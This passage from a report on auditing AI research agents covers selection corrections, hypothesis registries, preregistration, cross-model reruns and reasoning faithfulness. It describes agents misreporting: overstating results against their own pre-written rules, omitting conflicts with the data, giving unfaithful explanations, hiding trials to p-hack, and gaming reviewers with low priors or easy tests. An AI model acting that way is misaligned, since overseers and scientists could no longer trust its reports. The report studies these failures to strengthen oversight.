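| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.305 |
| Partial correction (CESS) | 0.158 | 0.229 |

On the review questions, CESS kept about 55% of the correction and reduced the error by 9.2% compared with the simple average of the documents read. The full correction did worse than the simple average, as did using weights without predictions, which had an error of 0.188. Both of these methods are unbiased in theory, but four documents are too few for their errors to average out.

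On the public agent, CESS reduced the error by 60.1%, but the predictions alone, which ignore everything the agent read, reduced it by 58%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a reasonable guess about every document in the pool, and little from correcting the agent's selection. The baseline was also weak, because it averaged only two documents.

The benefit of the weights is clearer when the order of the documents changes. Xiao and colleagues listed supporting documents first in some searches and opposing ones first in others. An ideal estimate would be the same either way. On the review questions, CESS reduced the difference between the two orders by 39.4%. In searches of up to ten rounds on the debate topics, removing the selection weights from CESS raised the difference from 0.16 to 0.43, while the error stayed about the same (0.307 without the weights and 0.310 with them).

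A simpler method had a smaller error in those ten-round searches, at 0.243. It took the average of the documents the agent had read and moved it three quarters of the way towards the typical answer on other questions. Its sensitivity to document order was 0.24, which was higher than that of CESS. An auditor who mainly wants an accurate number might prefer the simpler method if similar questions with known answers are available. The case for CESS is stronger if the auditor worries that a person or search engine has arranged the results to favour one side.

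The pool target also has limits. It gives every document equal weight, so a weak study counts as much as a strong one. On the review questions, the score reflects the direction of an effect but not its size. If the pool is one-sided, even a perfect correction will reproduce that bias.

### What a correction cannot measure

Comparing the corrected estimates from two searches does not show an auditor how much an agent's search habits changed what it read. Xiao and colleagues prove that if a method gives the pool target on average for every search policy, then the difference between its estimates for any two policies averages zero, however much the policies differ.

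In the two-document example, suppose a second search engine gives the opposing document the 80% chance. The average score of what the agent reads then falls from 0.6 to −0.6, a shift of 1.2, which is more than half of the scale. Both corrected estimates still correctly average 0, so comparing them would not reveal this shift.

To measure the effect of an agent's choices, an auditor has to run the agent with and without them. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 searches on medical review questions, testing all four combinations of document selection (the agent's or uniform random) and stopping (the agent's or a fixed ten rounds). The directly measured effect of selection correlated at only about 0.25 with the difference between corrected estimates. The effect of stopping was hardly repeatable for individual questions, so an auditor would learn little about it from a single comparison.

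### Items the agent could never choose

When some items had no chance of selection, an auditor can still work out how much they could matter. Suppose a fraction ρ of the pool was unreachable, the reachable items have an average score of θ₊, and every score lies between L and U. Then the pool target lies between

(1 − ρ)θ₊ + ρL and (1 − ρ)θ₊ + ρU

If the agent could never have chosen 20% of the pool, and the reachable average is 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, the reachable part contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The unreachable part contributes between −0.2 and 0.2, so the target lies between 0.04 and 0.44. The auditor can be sure that the evidence favours the claim, but not by how much. If more than about 23% of the pool were unreachable, even the direction would be uncertain. The reachable average is an estimate, so the real interval should be somewhat wider.

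These bounds become nearly useless when an agent always takes its top choice. When Xiao and colleagues simulated deterministic selection, only 3.6% of the documents were reachable on average. The intervals always contained the true value, but they covered about 96% of the scale.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) narrows such bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar results. This assumption suits many physical settings, where a small change in temperature or concentration usually has a limited effect. The parabola agent's rightmost measurement was 56, at x = 5. If y can change by at most 15 for each unit of x, then y at x = 8 lies between 11 and 101. This range contains the true value of 80 and shows the auditor that the agent has not ruled out a better setting there.

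The limit of 15 has to come from knowledge of the chemistry. The steepest slope between any two of the agent's measurements is only 4, and using 4 as the limit would put y between 44 and 68, which wrongly excludes 80. If an agent measures only in a smooth region, its data will make other regions look smooth too. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several limits to see how much the conclusion depends on them.

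### From documents to physical experiments

Xiao and colleagues tested their correction only on documents. Several things would have to hold before a laboratory could use it on experiments.

The laboratory would need a pool listed in advance, or at least a defined range of settings with known frequencies. Listing the pool is easy for a plate of 28 wells. In a space of trillions of mixtures, any broad random rule would give each mixture a tiny chance of selection, so the correction would depend on how the agent's draws compare with the target distribution, and could be very noisy. A random number generator would also have to make the final draw, using probabilities that the agent could influence but never set to zero.

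Every item would have to remain available. An agent can open the same document twice, and the formula counts it each time, but a measurement can use up a sample, and a supernova fades. Once an item is gone, its selection probability is zero in every later round, which breaks the third condition. Other weights, such as those in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, allow for items that the agent can choose only once, but they also require overlap.

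The result would also have to be the same no matter when the agent measured it. Unlike a document's score, which does not depend on what the agent read before, a physical measurement can depend on residue from the previous sample or on instrument drift during the day. Random noise that averages to zero would only make the estimate less precise, but drift could bias it, because the agent's choices also change over the day. Failed measurements would cause a similar bias if, for example, the most concentrated mixtures clogged the instrument most often.

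Finally, the average over the pool would have to be worth knowing. It could show how often a family of recipes works or, for a model fixed beforehand, how large the errors are across all settings. It would not help an agent searching only for the best recipe. An auditor of that agent would learn more by retesting the best recipe it found and measuring some randomly chosen others.

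## Auditing an agent's hypotheses, tests and reports

A random audit sample can show that an agent's conclusion is wrong, but not whether the agent chose poor tests, misread its results or reported them selectively. To find that out, an auditor has to follow the agent's reasoning, which most agents leave scattered through long logs. Several groups have therefore made agents record their hypotheses and beliefs as they work, commit to a plan in advance, or submit their work to a second model.

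### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

In July 2026 Izumi Takahara and Teruyasu Mizoguchi of the University of Tokyo proposed the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. It gives an agent a registry of hypotheses and a set of tools for updating it. The agent builds up the record in four steps:

1. It proposes a hypothesis and records a result that the hypothesis predicts, along with a prior belief (the probability it gives the hypothesis) and its reasons.
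2. After a test, it attaches the result as evidence and marks it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive.
3. It states a new belief and explains the change. If the evidence comes from a computation or analysis, the registry accepts the change only if the agent certifies that the method was sound.
4. It can label the hypothesis "supported" if its belief is at least 0.8 and "refuted" if it is at most 0.2. It shelves hypotheses that it can't test further.

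New entries never overwrite old ones. Each entry also contains a code calculated from the one before, so that later tampering would be noticeable.

An auditor can use the recorded beliefs to work out how strong the agent thought its evidence was. If the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(results | hypothesis true) / P(results | hypothesis false)

In one run, two tests led the agent to raise its probability for a hypothesis about how metal atoms are arranged in a crystal from 0.45 to 0.83. The odds rose from 0.82 to 4.9, so the agent treated the results as about six times as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. A chemist could check whether that ratio is reasonable. The parabola agent would fail this check, because a curve with a second peak predicts the same results near x = 3.

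Takahara and Mizoguchi compared an agent using the protocol with a planning agent, which plans, acts and replans. Both used GPT-5.5, with three runs each. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates, while the agent with the protocol regularly moved from evidence to a belief update. The difference is partly a result of the design, since only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The comparison also did not measure whether the protocol made the agent's conclusions more accurate.

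The protocol is vulnerable to confirmation bias because the agent sets its own beliefs and certifies its own evidence. Across three research tasks, every hypothesis with an initial belief above 0.7 ended up "supported". The agent may have been right about all of them, or it may not have tested them rigorously enough. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started with an average belief of 0.81, already above the threshold for support.

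### Audited epistemic exploration

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) introduced EpiCompass, a system that makes conflicts with the data harder to overlook. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the result of any experiment. After every new experiment, EpiCompass reruns the hypotheses on all the experiments so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The language model then divides its belief among the hypotheses. When it needs a new hypothesis, it drafts four and picks one by its fit to the evidence and its novelty. Before giving its final answer, it must review the whole record, and it can run more tests if its budget allows.

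Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass with three language models on simulated problems with hidden laws. On NewtonBench, where agents look for altered laws of physics, accuracy rose from 46.6%, 37.7% and 66.5% with a basic agent to 60.9%, 53.0% and 72.1%. They also classified the errors of one model over 243 runs with each method:

| Error | Basic agent | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the agent's own data do not support | 25.1% | 19.8% |
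| Keeping a belief despite recognising contrary evidence | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Exploring too narrowly | 16.9% | 14.8% |

The fall in narrow exploration is small enough to be due to chance, so the record seems to help agents revise their beliefs more than find new places to look. Replaying a hypothesis can't reveal a conflict in a region where the agent has no data.

Better record-keeping also explains only part of the improvement. The researchers removed the components one after another. NewtonBench accuracy fell by 3.2 points when they removed belief updates, by another 3.1 when they removed the final review, and by another 6.8 when the agent no longer drafted several candidates. On a chemistry benchmark, belief updates accounted for 11.1 of the 14.8 points lost. These shares might have been different if the researchers had removed the components in another order.

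### Preregistration by agents

Preregistration means publicly recording hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting the data. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that preregisters psychology experiments. Its agents wrote hypotheses, exclusion rules and planned analyses before they received any data. People checked and launched the online study, which recruited 288 participants for tests of visual memory and mental rotation.

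In the first study, two of the five registered hypotheses received partial support and the other three received none. Wehr and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that built the system, take this as evidence that the system did not distort its results to fit its hypotheses. That is a reasonable inference for these five, but the count cannot show whether the system chose its questions well or explained its failed predictions fairly.

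The second and third studies are weaker examples of preregistration, because they reused the first study's data. Readers have to trust that nothing from the first analysis influenced the later plans. The system calculated that the two studies needed 120 and 566 participants, but only 277 participants had usable data. The third paper was unclear about whether the study used its registered threshold of 70% or one of 65%. Preregistration did not prevent these departures, but it gave human reviewers a plan to compare with the report.

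### When an agent can run a thousand trials first

Suppose there is no real effect and an agent privately tries 1,000 analyses, each with a 5% false positive rate. About 50 will look significant. If the agent preregisters one of these and tests it on new data, it has only a 5% chance of another false positive. But if it retests the result on the data it has already searched, it will get the same result again. An agent could also register all 1,000 plans, test each on new data and publish only the 50 or so that succeed, so readers need to see every registration.

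Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, discusses this problem for studies in which AI agents are the subjects. In a simulation of anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards an irrelevant number, effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices. Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, while some economists argue that it is then pointless. Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Researchers could lie about this, but a laboratory could automatically log all its agent's trials, as long as the agent cannot run any outside the logged system.

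Disclosure still doesn't produce new data. For research that uses a language model to label data, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register the whole procedure, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. In one test, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and choosing the second day at least 53% of the time counted as a false effect. Of 44 setups that produced this effect on one model, 32 failed to do so on the next. In a preregistered trial covering two tasks, 6 of 7 setups failed to reproduce their false effect.

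If each set of 100 judgments were like 100 coin flips, 31% of setups would reach 53% by luck, and about 69% of those would miss it the next time, which is close to the observed 73%. These figures therefore do not show that the method stops deliberate manipulation that would work on any model. The method is still useful for catching lucky results, and an agent with a laboratory can get the same protection from fresh samples.

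### Reruns by a model from another family

Fujimura had a reviewer using Claude Opus 5.5 rerun five studies by an agent that used GPT-6.1 Sol. The reviewer reproduced the numbers reported in every first draft and raised 40 objections, the most important about interpretation. In one study, the agent had planned to scramble its satellite data as a control. The scrambled data worked about as well as the real data, but the draft presented the real data as an improvement, without applying a rule that the agent had written before seeing the results. The reviewer could catch this because the plan was on record, and after the review the agent reported that it had not established an improvement.

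The rerun used the agent's own code, so it would not reveal a design error in that code. For example, rerunning the straight-line agent's analysis would give a slope of 1 again. The reviewer also did not check the final versions.

A second model may also share the first one's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Other research has typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the earlier formula for averaging correlated errors, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

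Models also tend to make the same errors on multiple-choice tests. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so using more accurate models may not solve the problem.

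Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested an auditor more directly in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* Two models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and an auditing model judged what each quotation established without seeing which side had proposed it. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more reliable or more independent of a single model's verdicts. The study used fairly small open models to check facts, so a stronger auditor might do better on research.

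Errors that a reviewer shares with the agent matter little when it only reruns a calculation, because the computer does the arithmetic, but they matter more when it judges an interpretation. A human expert or an experiment with a different instrument would check the interpretation more independently.

### Whether the record matches the reasoning

These records rely on the reasons an agent gives for choosing an experiment, which may not be its real reasons. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of this problem by Turpin and others. In one test, Turpin's team gave models worked examples in which the answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

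Those models are old, but newer ones also leave gaps in their accounts. The agents that kept a textbook answer after researchers reversed the data usually didn't mention the conflict. Agents can get even simple facts wrong. In three of Fujimura's five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura used a separate log for all the times, and mistakes like this are a good reason to keep some records outside the agent's control.

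An auditor can test whether a result affected an agent's conclusion without trusting the agent's explanation. The auditor restarts the agent from an earlier point in its log, sometimes with the real result and sometimes with a changed one, and repeats each version because the agent's answers vary. Suppose the agent accepts its hypothesis in 18 of 20 reruns with the real result and 17 of 20 with the opposite result. The result then had little influence, even if the agent's written explanation relies on it.

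Evidence-grounded accuracy uses the same idea. Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence from their fact-checking task and found that the systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. They don't count all of these verdicts as errors, since a model may have memorized the answer. This kind of test shows whether a result mattered but not why, and it doesn't cover experiments the agent never ran.

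A laboratory can avoid part of the problem by having a separate program choose the next experiment based on the beliefs in the registry. But the agent could still record beliefs that don't match how it interprets the results.

### Who could require these records

Some existing rules cover parts of such an audit. In the United States, the FDA's 1997 regulation on electronic records, known as Part 11, requires time-stamped audit trails for records that the agency's other rules demand, and states that "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." This would cover a deleted reading in many drug company laboratories, but not most university research. The audit trail must show who changed a record and when, but need not record why an agent chose one experiment over another.

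Publishers' rules mainly concern who is responsible for a paper. According to Wehr and colleagues, all major scientific publishers require human authorship or a "substantive intellectual contribution" from human researchers, and so exclude fully autonomous papers. A human author can meet that requirement without publishing the agent's log. *Reproducibility* reported in October 2025 that AI research venues did not require preregistration.

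Stricter requirements for agents' research records have only been proposed so far. Vaccaro recommends that journals and conferences "explicitly encourage or require preregistration" for experiments on AI agents. Funders could make preregistration a condition of a grant, as some already do for clinical trials. Ding and colleagues offer reviewers a checklist that links each disclosure to the failure it could reveal. A laboratory does not have to wait for journals, conferences or funders, because it controls the agent's software and can build the registry, the log and the reruns into it.

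### What the audits cost

A review can take little computing time. Fujimura's reviewer took 20 to 73 minutes per study, compared with 6.5 to 11.7 hours of work by the agent. New data cost more than computing. In each study by Wehr and colleagues, computing cost about $114 and participants cost about $4,500. Thomas and colleagues calculate from recent release dates that the median wait for a new language model would be about 10 days.

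Strict standards of evidence can also leave questions unanswered. The system that required audited quotations abstained on almost half of its claims and got at most 164 of 300 right, compared with 186 for the best single model. Abstaining may be worthwhile when a false claim would enter the scientific record, but it is a drawback when an agent is only choosing which mixture to try next and each trial takes little compute.

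The risk of rewarding formal compliance is harder to measure. If reviewers favour records with large belief changes, an agent can start with artificially low priors. If they require disconfirming tests, it can choose tests it expects its hypothesis to pass easily. Reviewers could reduce this risk by picking a few decisions at random, rerunning them with altered evidence and asking an expert whether the chosen test could have exposed a mistake. This takes more work than checking that every field is complete, and the expert can also be wrong.
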